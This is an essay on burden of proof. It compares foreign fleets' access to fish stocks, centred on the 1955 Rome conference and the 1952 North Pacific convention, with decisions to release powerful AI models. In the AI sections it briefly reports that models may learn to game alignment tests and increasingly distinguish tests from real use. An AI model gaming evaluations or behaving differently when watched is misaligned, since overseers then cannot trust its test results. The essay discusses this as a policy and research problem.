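# The burden of proof in access to fisheries and in the release of powerful AI models

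## What a burden of proof decides when the evidence is missing

A burden of proof is the duty to supply convincing evidence for a claim, and the party with that duty loses if the evidence falls short. Governments face the same problem as courts whenever they have to permit or forbid something before anyone knows whether it does serious harm.

Fishing disputes are an old example. A coastal state believes that foreign boats are overfishing a stock off its shore, that is, fishing so heavily that the catch the stock can sustain is falling, and it wants them to leave. The boats' owners say the stock is healthy, and nobody has surveyed it well enough to know who is right. If the coastal state has to prove overfishing, the boats keep fishing while scientists study the stock. If the owners have to prove that the stock can bear the catch, the boats have to leave and may lose several seasons over a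 worry that turns out to be groundless. Governments argued about such cases for much of the twentieth century, including at a technical conference in Rome in 1955.

AI companies now face a similar dispute over their most powerful models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies whose tests in 2025 could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards. They could not have released them on that evidence if the law had required them to prove that the models gave no such help. If the law had instead required a government to prove the danger first, the companies could have released the models without any safeguards.

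Models of this sort are frontier models, which are general-purpose (able to do many kinds of task) and at or near the highest capability of their time. Release means making a model available outside the company that built it, and it can be partial or full. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, release to a restricted group, and hosted access, in which the model stays on the company's computers and customers send it requests. Access is permission for particular people, firms or countries to use a model, so a company can release a model and still deny access to some of them. A company that releases open weights lets anyone download the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, and in practice it cannot recall the copies.

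### Six questions inside one phrase

People who argue about "the burden of proof" are often arguing about several questions at once. There are six, and a rule can combine the answers in almost any way.

| Question | Foreign boats off a coast | A new frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Who must show something? | The coastal state, or the boats' owners | A government, or the developer |
| What must they show? | That the stock is declining, or that these boats are the cause | That the model has a dangerous ability, or that its release would probably lead to harm |
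| To what standard? | A reasonable suspicion, "more likely than not", or near certainty | The same range, or a numerical limit on risk |
| Who judges? | Either government, a joint commission, or outside experts | The developer, a regulator, outside evaluators, or a court |
| What happens meanwhile? | The boats stay, leave, or fish under a limit | The company releases the model, holds it back, or opens it to selected users |
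| Who pays? | Someone funds the surveys; someone bears the lost catch or the damaged stock | Someone funds the tests; someone bears the lost use or the damage |

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the burden counts as met. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, made the same distinction in its 1996 guidelines for fisheries, which treat the burden as the responsibility for providing evidence and the standard as the criteria for judging it.

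The interim default is what people may do while the evidence is missing or disputed. It can allow an activity or forbid it. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) gives an example of each: a new driver may not drive until licensed, whereas a person whom the state wants to commit to an institution normally stays free until the state has made its case. Many defaults between a ban and unrestricted activity are also possible. The FAO guidelines call for all fishing to be authorized in advance, but not for every boat to stop until scientists have found every impact negligible. Under the guidelines, interim measures apply until a management plan exists. NASCO (2024), the intergovernmental body for North Atlantic salmon, notes that some stricter versions of precaution bar an activity until someone proves it safe.

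What a party must show can change the outcome even when the evidence stays the same. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the AI company Anthropic's account of the risks that arise when AI systems do AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The same evidence could therefore have led to opposite decisions, depending on whether the company had to show that catastrophic risk was low or that its models had not crossed the threshold.

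Companies also choose different things to measure. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared what leading developers had written about cyberattacks. OpenAI's threshold depended on what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's on how much extra harm to expect from it. A model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

### Producing evidence and persuading the judge

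Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence to avoid losing by default. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge once the evidence has been presented. In American employment law, the two can fall on different parties. When a worker has made an initial case of discrimination, the employer must produce a lawful reason for what it did, but it does not have to convince the court that this was the true reason. The worker still has to persuade the court that the employer discriminated.

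Fishing and AI laws can make the same split. A fishing law can require fleets to hand over their catch records and leave the coastal state to prove overfishing from them. An AI law can require a developer to publish test results and leave a regulator to prove danger, or it can go further and require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A duty to disclose is much lighter than a duty to prove safety, and it makes sense where one side holds most of the information but there is no reason to make that side lose every doubtful case.

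It matters who receives the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to non-public material, then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers could learn only part of what had persuaded it. A legislature that wanted to reach its own view would have had the same difficulty.

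### The two errors and the threshold between them

Whoever decides under uncertainty can mistakenly allow something harmful or block something harmless. Bengio and colleagues call this problem in AI policy an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

Simple arithmetic can weigh one mistake against the other. Let *p* be the probability that the activity is harmful. Let *L* be the loss from allowing it if it is harmful, and *G* the loss from blocking it if it is harmless, which is the gain people forgo. Both losses are relative to the right decision, which has a loss of zero.

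Allowing the activity is a mistake with probability *p*, and costs *pL* on average. Blocking it is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and costs (1 − *p*)*G* on average. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*

Adding *pG* to both sides gives *p*(*G* + *L*) > *G*, and dividing by *G* + *L* gives the rule:

**block when *p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)**

Suppose that allowing a harmful activity causes a loss of 9 and blocking a harmless one causes a loss of 1. Blocking is then better when the probability of harm is above a threshold of 1/10. If the probability is 0.3, the average loss is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 from allowing the activity and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from blocking it, so blocking is better. But a judge who applies the usual standard of civil courts, "more likely than not", will allow the activity, because 0.3 is less than one half.

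If the losses are swapped, so that the harm is a loss of 1 and a mistaken ban is a loss of 9, the threshold rises to 9/10. At a 0.7 probability of harm, allowing the activity has an expected loss of 0.7, and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. The same judge, applying "more likely than not", now blocks an activity that ought to go ahead, because that standard is right only when the two mistakes cause equal losses.

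Kaplow reaches this conclusion for licensing and other decisions about future conduct. For example, he says an examiner should want a different degree of confidence in someone who will drive an ordinary car than in someone who will drive a truck full of hazardous material. He also points out that multiplying both losses by the same number doesn't change the threshold, which people tend to miss when they say that the stakes are high. Losses of 9,000 and 1,000 give the same threshold as losses of 9 and 1. So the belief that an AI model could do both enormous harm and enormous good is not, by itself, a reason for caution or for haste.

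*The Uncertainty of Proof* sets out a version of this formula that John Kaplan published in 1968 for criminal juries, with the harm of convicting an innocent person in place of *G* and the harm of acquitting a guilty one in place of *L*. The FAO guidelines contain much the same idea, that the standard of proof should match the potential risk to the resource and also take account of the expected benefits of fishing.

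Page applied the reasoning to chemicals in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation* (1983). His example is an anti-nausea drug that may cause birth defects. Ten million women take it, and each gains relief worth $30, for a total of $300 million. If the drug is to blame, it injures 1,000 children at a cost of $1 million each, or $1 billion in total. Wrongly withdrawing the drug loses the $300 million in relief. Wrongly keeping it loses $700 million, the $1 billion in injuries minus the $300 million in relief. The expected losses are equal when the probability that the drug is to blame is 0.3, so a court that puts that probability at 0.45 should find against the manufacturer even though the drug is probably not to blame.

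Page also works out an uncomfortable side effect of a low threshold, which is that the court acts against many harmless drugs. Suppose there are 1,000 such drugs. For 300 of them the evidence is weak and the court puts the probability of harm at 0.1, for 500 it is 0.4, and for 200 it is 0.8. A court with a threshold of 0.3 acts against 700 drugs. It can expect 340 of those to be harmless, and 30 of the drugs it leaves alone to be harmful. A court that requires harm to be "more likely than not" acts against only 200 drugs, and can expect 40 of those to be harmless and 230 harmful drugs to stay on sale. The cautious court makes more mistakes, 370 against 270, but if every case has the stakes of the first, its mistakes cost about $123 billion, compared with about $173 billion for the other court. Critics of a cautious rule can always point to a long list of harmless things it stopped, but that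 list alone does not show that the rule was a bad one.

### When nobody agrees on the probability

All of this assumes that *p* is known, but in hard cases the parties dispute the probability itself. Page imagines a plaintiff who puts it at 0.8 and a defendant who puts it at 0.2. The court finds the defendant slightly more credible. If it then adopts the defendant's figure, which is below the threshold of 0.3, it takes no action against the drug. But because the court also gives the plaintiff's figure some credence, its own estimate should lie between the two, perhaps at 0.45, which is well above the threshold.

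A subtler error arises when the possible harm is large and the judge is very unsure of the risk. With the earlier losses of 9 and 1, the threshold is 0.1. If the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the risk is 0.02 and a 40% chance that it is 0.3, the risk is more likely than not below the threshold, and a judge who applies that test allows the activity. But the expected loss depends on the average of the two estimates, which is 0.132 and so above the threshold. Page concludes that the "more likely than not" test tends to be too lax when the potential harm is large relative to the benefit. He concedes that it is easier to grasp than an average over uncertain probabilities, and may be more practical for that reason.

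The risk is harder to estimate for frontier models. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to game them. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. An estimate of 0.3 for such a risk is a judgment, and another competent person may estimate 0.01. There is also a dispute about whether calculations of this kind should set legal standards. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, questions their use for preventive criminal sanctions, where the probability concerns a crime that a person has not committed. The objection is weaker for a ban on boats or software, which punishes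 nobody, but the calculation still needs a believable probability.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that both mistakes are final, but often one of them is not. With losses of 9 and 1, the threshold is 10%. If a ban lasts only until a study is finished, and a harmless activity loses a tenth of its value in the meantime, *G* falls to 0.1 and the threshold drops to about 1%. If instead someone can stop a harmful activity early, after a tenth of the damage, *L* falls to 0.9 and the threshold rises to about 53%. The choice of interim default should therefore depend heavily on which mistake people can correct later.

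A government can send boats home at the end of a season, but FAO warns that changes in fisheries are only slowly reversible, and its guidelines allow up to two or three decades for corrective measures to work. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not open weights, whose release creates what *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls "permanent and widely distributed access". Other things being equal, this is a reason for more caution about open weights than about a hosted service. Delay does lasting harm too. Kaplow notes that the prospect of a refusal can discourage investment, for example in drug research, long before anyone applies for permission.

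A decision-maker can also grant partial access. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm from a model by an exposure factor that depends on the form of release. Public access through a hosted service counts as 1, and access for a restricted group counts as less than 1. Open weights can count as more than 1, since people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. They present these values as illustrative assumptions, and this part of their analysis has the weakest evidence. But the factor shows that a decision-maker can refuse to allow publication of the weights and still allow the model to be released in another form.

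Evidence also costs money, and the formula does not settle who should pay for it. In the first example, the best available choice, blocking, still has an expected loss of 0.7 because the activity may be harmless. A survey that settled the matter for certain would remove that loss, so it would be worth buying at any price below 0.7. Whether anyone pays for it depends on both the burden of proof and the default. Owners whose boats may fish until somebody proves overfishing have little reason to fund a survey that could end their season. If the boats must leave until the owners prove the stock healthy, the owners have a strong reason to fund one, though also a reason to withhold results that hurt them, and the coastal state need not fund one itself. A developer and a regulator face the same incentives over safety tests.

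*L* and *G* are meant to include everyone's losses, but the person who decides may bear only some of them. Suppose a developer would keep the whole gain from a release but suffer only a ninth of the harm, so that its own *L* and *G* are both 1. Its private threshold is then one half, and at a 30% chance of harm it releases a model that society would be better off without. This gives some weight to the complaint in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) that, under current safety frameworks, the developer picks the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards sufficient. Outside review can help, but its terms limit how much. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal report. Anthropic could also veto publication, although it asked for no redactions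 and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A coastal state that judges its own case has the opposite bias. Most of the loss from a mistaken ban falls on foreign crews and their customers. If the state counts only a tenth of that loss, its threshold for a ban drops to about 1%, and it will expel the boats on a suspicion that a neutral judge would dismiss.

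## The Rome conference of 1955 and the treaty that never was

A treaty can take such decisions away from the coastal state, and by one account this happened in 1955. The account is Oreskes's *A Historical Analysis of U.S. Fisheries Science, Development and Management, 1945-1995*, a short research summary published in June 2008 by California Sea Grant, a marine research program. It says the United States pushed for an international treaty on maximum sustainable yield (MSY), "eventually adopted in 1955 in Rome". MSY is the largest average catch that a fish stock can, in theory, supply year after year. According to the summary, foreign boats could then fish off any coast, and a nation that wanted to exclude them "had to first prove its fish were over exploited".

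The Rome conference produced no treaty. A treaty like the one in the summary would have settled who had to prove what, and what the boats could do in the meantime. The summary refers to "the historians" in the third person, so the word "treaty" may not be Naomi Oreskes's own. *A Historical Analysis of the Collapse of Pacific Groundfish* (Oreskes and Finley, 2007), the final report on the same project, came out a year before the summary and mentions only recommendations to the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts proposals for international law.

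### A meeting that could not make law

The United Nations General Assembly called for the conference in December 1954. In its resolution (reprinted in the United Nations' *Report of the International Technical Conference*, 1955), it asked for "appropriate scientific and technical recommendations" that would not prejudge related problems the Assembly had yet to consider. The Assembly would then send the conference's report to the International Law Commission as "a further technical contribution". Representatives of forty-five states met at FAO's headquarters in Rome from April 18 to May 10, 1955, and produced a report but no treaty for governments to sign or ratify.

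The delegates also agreed that they were not competent to give an opinion on the proper width of the territorial sea (the belt of water that a state governs as its own) or on how far a coastal state's control over fishing extended. They therefore could not give foreign boats a right to fish off any coast.

The boats' governments already claimed such a right under an older rule, the freedom of the high seas. Finley (2007), in *The Tragedy of Enclosure*, quotes the American version from a 1955 State Department document, under which no state had to recognize more than three miles of territorial waters and every country was free to fish beyond them. So foreign boats could fish by default long before the Rome conference.

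### Why the United States wanted the conference

The United States had itself helped to weaken that default. In 1945 President Truman declared that his country could create zones off its coast to conserve fish. It never created any, but Latin American governments used the declaration to justify excluding foreign boats, particularly tuna boats. Finley counts ten that had claimed wider powers by 1955. Mexico claimed nine miles, Argentina and Panama claimed the continental shelf, and seven others, including Chile, Ecuador and Peru, claimed 200 miles.

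American fishing companies wanted opposite rules in different places. The tuna fleet worked far from home, often off other countries' coasts, and the industry wanted those waters open. The salmon industry wanted to keep Japanese boats out of the waters off Bristol Bay in Alaska. Wilbert Chapman, the State Department's first fisheries attaché, found a way to argue for both. His 1949 policy aimed at the "maximum production of food from the sea on a sustained basis". By this reasoning, keeping newcomers out wasted food if a stock could yield more, but if it was already yielding its maximum, they would add nothing to the catch and might ruin the stock. The State Department could therefore treat Latin American tuna as underused and Alaskan salmon as fully used.

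This had little scientific support. Pauly and Froese (2020), in *MSY needs no epitaph*, call Chapman's version of MSY a rhetorical device. He drew a bell-shaped curve of yield against fishing effort without a theory to justify its shape. Oreskes and Finley add that he cited no scientific papers, and that there was considerable evidence of overfishing in Bristol Bay even as American officials spoke of conserving its salmon.

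The State Department wanted to protect naval passage as well as fishing. According to *Maximum sustained yield* (Finley and Oreskes, 2013), officials feared that countries allowed to restrict fishing in their waters might go on to restrict the passage of warships. The disputes were also turning violent. In 1954 Peru seized whaling ships owned by Aristotle Onassis, and a Peruvian court fined him $3 million. Three weeks before the Rome conference, Ecuador seized two American fishing vessels, and gunfire from its patrol boat seriously wounded a seaman.

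The International Law Commission had meanwhile proposed an international authority with binding powers over fishing on the high seas. William Herrington, who led on fisheries at the State Department, opposed both that authority and a Latin American agreement on 200-mile limits. A worldwide conference on technical questions would give the other distant-water nations a vote and keep territorial claims off the agenda. Finley shows from the department's files that Herrington drafted the provisional agenda and visited governments from Ottawa to Havana to gain their support. Chapman, who by 1955 was working for the tuna industry, later recalled a plan to begin with "impeccable conservation science" and lead the delegates step by step to the American position.

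### Votes with a margin of one

On May 5 the delegates departed from part of the plan. They voted 18 to 17, with 8 abstentions, to state in the report that conservation programs should take account of the coastal state's "special interests" in keeping nearby high-seas stocks productive. Chapman kept a list of the votes, which Finley reproduces, and put the Latin American and Asian countries, Iceland and Yugoslavia under the heading "Against us". The United States was in the minority with Japan, Britain, most of western Europe and the Soviet Union. The statement gave coastal states no new power, but it acknowledged an interest that the distant-water nations had hoped to keep out of the report.

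Two days later Cuba and Mexico put forward a proposal on the position of the coastal state. Norway moved that it was outside the scope of the conference, and the delegates agreed by 21 votes to 20, with 3 abstentions. According to a secret State Department bulletin, *Current Economic Developments* (1955), the Latin American countries had wanted the conference to decide that a coastal state should regulate the fisheries off its coast whenever the states concerned could not agree on a conservation program. This would have created a new default, with the coastal state in charge until the states reached an agreement. If one of the 21 had voted the other way, the conference would have had to debate the idea, though it might still have rejected it.

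The delegates also could not settle another form of the same question. They noted that when a foreign fleet starts fishing hard just outside heavily fished inshore waters, overfishing may occur before the countries involved can arrange any controls. According to the United Nations report, opinion was "more or less evenly divided" on whether the coastal state should start a conservation program in the meantime, and the problem needed further study. The 2008 summary thus credits the conference with a firm rule on a point that the delegates expressly left open.

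Chile, Peru and Ecuador took care that nobody could read even the agreed text as binding them. Chile and Peru abstained on the two sections on international procedures and general conclusions. They objected that parts of these sections went beyond the conference's mandate and mainly reflected the views of a group without a decisive majority, and they declared that their own laws and treaties took precedence. Ecuador accepted the section on procedures only on the understanding that it described opinions and made no recommendations.

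The State Department was still content. Its bulletin reported that the results "substantially reinforce the US position on fisheries conservation". Officials were especially pleased that the conclusions showed states could conserve fish without owning the high seas, since governments usually cited conservation when they claimed wider waters. The officials did not report winning any right to fish. Finley notes that the Peruvian newspaper *La Nación* celebrated the vote on special interests as a significant victory for the other side.

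### How maximum sustainable yield works

The delegates did agree that the main objective of conservation was the "optimum sustainable yield", so as to secure a maximum supply of food. The State Department paraphrased this as the maximum yield that a stock could sustain. The American biologist Milner Schaefer had published a proper theory of the idea in 1954.

Schaefer started from the logistic model of population growth. A small stock has plenty of food and space but few fish to breed, so it adds little weight in a year. A stock that fills its habitat also adds little, because deaths cancel out new growth. Growth is fastest in between. If *B* is the weight of the stock, *r* its growth rate when food and space are plentiful, and *K* the largest stock the habitat can support, then

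yearly growth = *rB*(1 − *B*/*K*)

The right-hand side equals (*r*/*K*) × *B* × (*K* − *B*). The last two factors add up to *K*, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Growth therefore peaks at *rK*/4 a year, when the stock is half of *K*. A fleet that takes this amount leaves the stock unchanged, and no larger catch can be sustained.

A stock with a growth rate of 0.4 in waters that can support 1,000 tonnes grows fastest at 500 tonnes, when it adds 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 tonnes a year, so its MSY is 100 tonnes a year. In Pauly and Froese's equation, next year's stock is this year's stock plus growth minus catch. If foreign boats arrive when the stock is at 500 tonnes and raise the total catch to 130 tonnes, the stock after one season is 500 + 100 − 130 = 470 tonnes.

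The smaller stock then grows more slowly, so the same catch does more damage each year. After five seasons about 339 tonnes remain, and after ten only 46. In the eleventh season only about 63 tonnes exist, so the boats cannot catch their 130, and if they take what is there the stock is gone.

Nobody could foresee this from the record of landings. The boats bring home 130 tonnes in each of the first ten seasons, although they have to work harder to find the fish. Michael Graham, the head of British fisheries research, described a similar case in nineteenth-century Britain in a paper for the conference, published in the United Nations' *Papers Presented at the International Technical Conference* (1956). In 1883 a Royal Commission began hearing that each vessel was catching less despite better gear, even if the total catch might be growing. It reported that it could not decide how much of this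 was true. A House of Commons committee was not convinced until 1893.

### How long it takes to prove a decline

Surveys of the stock are better evidence than landings, but they are never exact. Suppose that in the same example the coastal state surveys the stock before the foreign boats arrive and again after every season. Each survey has a random error with a standard deviation of 100 tonnes, so about two-thirds of the results fall within 100 tonnes of the stock's true size. The state fits a straight line through all its results so far. To prove a decline, it must show a downward slope so steep that a steady stock would produce it by chance only one time in twenty.

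| Seasons fished | Stock left (tonnes) | Growth in the next year (tonnes) | Chance that the surveys prove a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 408 | 97 | 17% |
| 5 | 339 | 90 | 38% |
| 6 | 298 | 84 | 55% |
| 8 | 197 | 63 | 89% |
| 10 | 46 | 18 | over 99% |

The state has to wait six seasons for a better-than-even chance of proving its case, and by then the stock has fallen by 40%, to 298 tonnes. Cutting the catch to the maximum sustainable yield of 100 tonnes would no longer stop the decline, because a stock of that size adds only 84 tonnes a year. If all fishing stops, the stock passes 500 tonnes again in the third year.

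A weaker standard of proof would let the state prove its case sooner. If any downward slope counted as proof, the state would have a 75% chance of success after only three seasons, with 408 tonnes still in the water. But half of all steady stocks would also show a downward slope, and the fleets fishing them would have to leave for no good reason. Better surveys would help both sides. With an error of 50 tonnes instead of 100, the state would have a better-than-even chance of meeting the strict standard after four seasons. But the countries that most wanted foreign boats to leave were often the least able to afford such surveys.

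Schaefer thought there was little danger in waiting. In the United Nations papers he described fish populations as resilient. When fishing kills more of them, the survivors grow and breed faster, and he knew of no purely marine fishery that had driven a stock below the point of recovery. Fishing would normally stop before that point, because hunting for the last fish would not pay.

Pauly and Froese describe a later version of the model in which growth weakens once a stock falls below a quarter of its unfished size, because too few young fish join it. In the example, a stock of 130 tonnes would then add about 24 tonnes a year instead of 45. Boats also did not always stop when fishing became unprofitable because, as Finley points out, governments in the United States, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union were subsidizing their fleets.

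In his other paper for Rome, Schaefer treated a failure to find harm as evidence of safety. He reported that the effects of fishing on skipjack tuna were "so small that they cannot be detected in the presence of variations" from other causes, and inferred that the stock could probably support more fishing. He may well have been right about skipjack, whose numbers vary widely from year to year. In the example, though, the stock loses 18% of its weight in the first three seasons, and surveys would miss the decline about five times out of six. The value of a negative result depends on how likely the survey was to detect a decline.

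As Finley describes his approach, Graham instead wanted governments to limit nets and mesh sizes early, while the research was still going on, so that young fish could grow and spawn before being caught. He was mainly concerned about the fishermen, who he thought would otherwise keep increasing their effort while earning less from the catch. Fleets whose stocks turned out not to need the limits would bear the cost.

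### Who had to prove what

Finley argues chiefly that the conference settled this choice in favor of the distant-water fleets. In her account, it let fishing continue until scientists could prove overfishing, and it shifted the burden of proof from the countries with large fleets to poor countries that could not fund the science. The 2008 summary condenses this argument and adds a treaty.

Some passages in the United Nations report support her. The delegates wrote that recommendations for regulations should rest only on prior scientific investigation. They observed that a lack of statistics made it difficult to suggest any conservation measures for several old fisheries in the Indian and Pacific Oceans. Fishing there could therefore continue. Finley also found a memo by D. B. Finn, the director of FAO's fisheries division, who took the conclusions to mean that governments could not justify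 conservation measures without scientific evidence.

But paragraph 16 of the report calls for conservation measures when scientific evidence shows that fishing harms the stock "or that such effects are likely". This is a much lower standard than the one in the summary. It requires evidence rather than proof of damage, and it allows action before the harm has happened. Oreskes and Finley quote these words but conclude that the aim was to harvest fish until the stock reached a critical point and only then apply conservation measures. In the example, a government that applied paragraph 16 as written could have acted as soon as it knew that a stock adding 100 tonnes a year was losing 130.

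The report also gives research duties to every nation that fishes at sea, not only to the coastal state. Each must collect adequate records of its catch and fishing effort, and should carry out biological studies, preferably from the start of a fishery. To a lawyer this looks like a burden of production, and it falls on the fleets' own governments. The delegates did not say who would lose if the evidence remained unclear.

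Rome probably did not shift the burden of proof either. Graham's history quotes an 1883 speech in which the biologist T. H. Huxley said that lawmakers should restrict fishermen only when the general interest clearly required it. If there was "any doubt about the matter", he thought, whoever made an unnecessary law deserved a heavier punishment than the man who broke it. Graham wrote that this doctrine had guided fishery biologists ever since. Those who wanted limits had therefore carried the burden for about seventy years. In the 1950s, Latin American governments began trying to reverse it in the waters off their coasts, and the State Department went to Rome to stop them.

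Finley also charges that the organizers sidelined scientific dissent. Sidney Holt, a young British scientist at FAO, wrote a paper criticizing the idea of a maximum catch, but the published volume omits it. Finley thinks Herrington probably did not want it there, but she found no correspondence that explains the omission. The volume only partly supports her charge. She describes Schaefer as the only scientist to give two papers, but the table of contents also lists two by Graham, and Holt co-wrote another paper in the volume. The critics were heard, although they did not change the outcome.

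Finley reports that most writers take a kinder view of what the conference endorsed. They see MSY as a step forward because it meant recognizing that people could exhaust the great sea fisheries and would eventually have to regulate them. Finley argues instead that it gave politicians and the public a false sense of security. The fisheries scientists Pauly and Froese take a position in between. They share her low opinion of Chapman's curve, but they think that Schaefer gave the idea a sound basis a year before Rome and that the harm came from misuse. In their view MSY should be a limit and not a target, because a fleet that aims for it exactly has an even chance of leaving the stock too small. They would keep commercially important stocks near 60% of their unfished size. If they are right, Oreskes's statement that MSY has no scientific basis is true of Chapman's 1949 version but not of the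 model Schaefer brought to the conference.

Finley is more convincing about the practical effect, though it resulted less from any standard of proof than from the need for consent. The delegates concluded that conservation rules should come from agreements among all interested countries. About half of them also held that a coastal state should not apply its own measures to foreign boats on the high seas without the agreement of the other states concerned. A coastal state could therefore show with an excellent survey that harm was likely and still have no way to make a fleet leave if the fleet's government disagreed. The conference suggested that countries might agree to consult impartial experts on scientific disputes, but the countries in the dispute would choose the experts and might still have to approve their findings.

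## The agreements of 1952 and 1958 that did set a test

Two other agreements did bind the governments that joined them. Each set out what somebody had to show before a government was obliged to keep its boats off a stock or make them follow another country's rules. Canada, Japan and the United States signed the *International Convention for the High Seas Fisheries of the North Pacific Ocean* in Tokyo in May 1952, three years before the Rome conference. A United Nations conference in Geneva adopted the other, a general convention on high-seas fishing, in April 1958.

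### Keeping newcomers out of the North Pacific

The Tokyo convention came into force in June 1953 and introduced the abstention principle, under which newcomers stay out of a stock that others already fish to the full, study and regulate. William Herrington was its principal author, according to Scheiber's *The 1953 International North Pacific Fisheries Convention*, and later drafted the provisional agenda for Rome.

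Under Article IV, a commission of the three countries could recommend that one of them abstain from a stock if the stock "reasonably satisfies" all of these conditions:

- Scientific research indicates that heavier fishing would not bring a substantial increase in yield "which can be sustained year after year".
- Every country that fishes the stock substantially limits or regulates its own boats by law, under a program based on research.
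- Scientists are studying the stock extensively to learn whether the boats are using it fully and what it needs to stay productive.

No country had to give up a stock that it had fished substantially at any time in the previous 25 years, with allowances for interruptions such as war. Canada and the United States also exempted each other in waters from the Gulf of Alaska southward, and in practice the newcomer was Japan.

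The words "year after year" matter because extra fishing can raise the catch at first and then lower it. Van Cleve (1957), in *The Economic and Scientific Basis of the Principle of Abstention*, a background paper for the Geneva conference, worked through a model fishery that takes half of the available fish each year. If new boats raise that share to 70%, the total catch rises by about 9% in the first year, because they take fish that would otherwise have been left in the water. The catch then drops below its old level. A newcomer who pointed only to the first year would seem to have shown that the stock could support more fishing.

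Formally, the countries already fishing had to show that a stock met the conditions for closure. They supplied the research, and the commission could act only by unanimous vote, so Japan could block any new closure. But for the most important stocks, which were listed in an annex, the three governments recognized in advance, in Article V, that the conditions were met. They also barred the commission from reviewing those stocks for five years. After that it had to check them annually, but taking one off the list also required a unanimous vote. When the evidence was unclear, Japan therefore had to stay out of the listed stocks but could fish any others.

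The annex covered salmon, halibut and herring off North America. For salmon, the negotiators drew a line through the Bering Sea and the Aleutian Islands at about 175 degrees west, and Japan agreed not to fish for North American salmon east of it. Japanese boats could still catch king crab in Bristol Bay.

Nobody knew in 1952 where Asian and American salmon mixed, so the line was provisional. The three governments' *Protocol to the International Convention for the High Seas Fisheries* (1952), reprinted by the U.S. Marine Mammal Commission, required the fisheries commission to study the question and to move the line only if someone could show "beyond a reasonable doubt" that another one divided the fish more fairly. If the commission could not agree, three scientists from other countries would decide by majority. The standard of proof that protects defendants in criminal courts thus applied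 to any proposal to move the line, whichever side made it. The Americans came to regret the arrangement, since many Bristol Bay salmon turned out to swim well west of the line, where Japanese boats could catch them. The line did not move until the governments renegotiated it in 1978.

### Did the stocks deserve their protection?

Halibut was the best case for the principle. Canada and the United States had regulated it jointly for 26 years when Van Cleve wrote. The catch had risen from 44.2 million pounds in 1931 to 71.2 million in 1954, and boats took the larger catch with only about half to two-thirds of the earlier effort. The two governments had spent more than $2.5 million on halibut research and management since 1924. Even so, Van Cleve would not say definitely that the stock was at its maximum sustainable yield.

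Bristol Bay salmon was a weaker case. The catch of red salmon, the main species there, had peaked at 24.7 million fish in 1938 and had generally declined since. A declining stock could still pass the test on yield. If fishing had cut the stock in the earlier example to 200 tonnes, fishing it harder would reduce the sustainable catch further, so the evidence would indicate that heavier fishing brought no lasting gain. A country that had overfished a stock could therefore shut others out, provided it was now studying the stock and restraining its own boats.

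Van Cleve answered that restraint and research cost money, and that nobody would pay for them if newcomers could take the benefit. The United States government had spent over $18 million on Alaskan salmon in thirty years, and the canning companies had added more than $800,000 for research in Bristol Bay since 1947. This is a serious argument about incentives, but it doesn't explain why the fish should go to whoever came first, since a stock that can yield 100 tonnes a year can yield that much whether the boats are Japanese or American.

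Shigeru Oda, a Japanese jurist who later sat on the International Court of Justice, criticized abstention by comparing it to acquisitive prescription, the legal doctrine by which long possession turns into ownership. He called abstention "completely contrary to the concept of freedom of the high seas". Many Japanese commentators also believed that the United States had extracted the deal by duress, since Japan was still under occupation during the talks in late 1951.

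Scheiber disputes this using archival evidence. American officials insisted on treating Japan as a sovereign equal and at one point feared the talks would collapse. He also shows that Japanese officials saw an advantage in the strict conditions. Australia wanted Japanese fleets out of all Southern Hemisphere waters, but no other fishery around the Pacific or Indian Oceans had the scientific management that the Tokyo convention required. Japan could cite the convention as a precedent and ask Australia for evidence it did not have. Whatever pressure Japan faced in 1951, it kept to the agreement after 1963, when it could have left on a year's notice.

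The reviews also favored Japan more than once. In 1961 the International North Pacific Fisheries Commission (1961) recommended removing one stock from the list, the herring off the American coast south of the Strait of Juan de Fuca. The commission's *Amendments to the International Convention for the High Seas Fisheries* (1963) records that in November 1962 it found that halibut in the eastern Bering Sea and herring west of the Queen Charlotte Islands no longer qualified either. All three governments had accepted the change by May 1963. Canada and the United States would hardly have voted to reopen stocks to a competitor if the test had been a pure pretext. But salmon, the reason for the convention, stayed on the list.

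The principle also bound only the three countries that had signed. When South Korean boats fished for salmon in the eastern Bering Sea in 1969, the commission could only ask its members to take "appropriate measures" to deter them.

### The 1958 test, article by article

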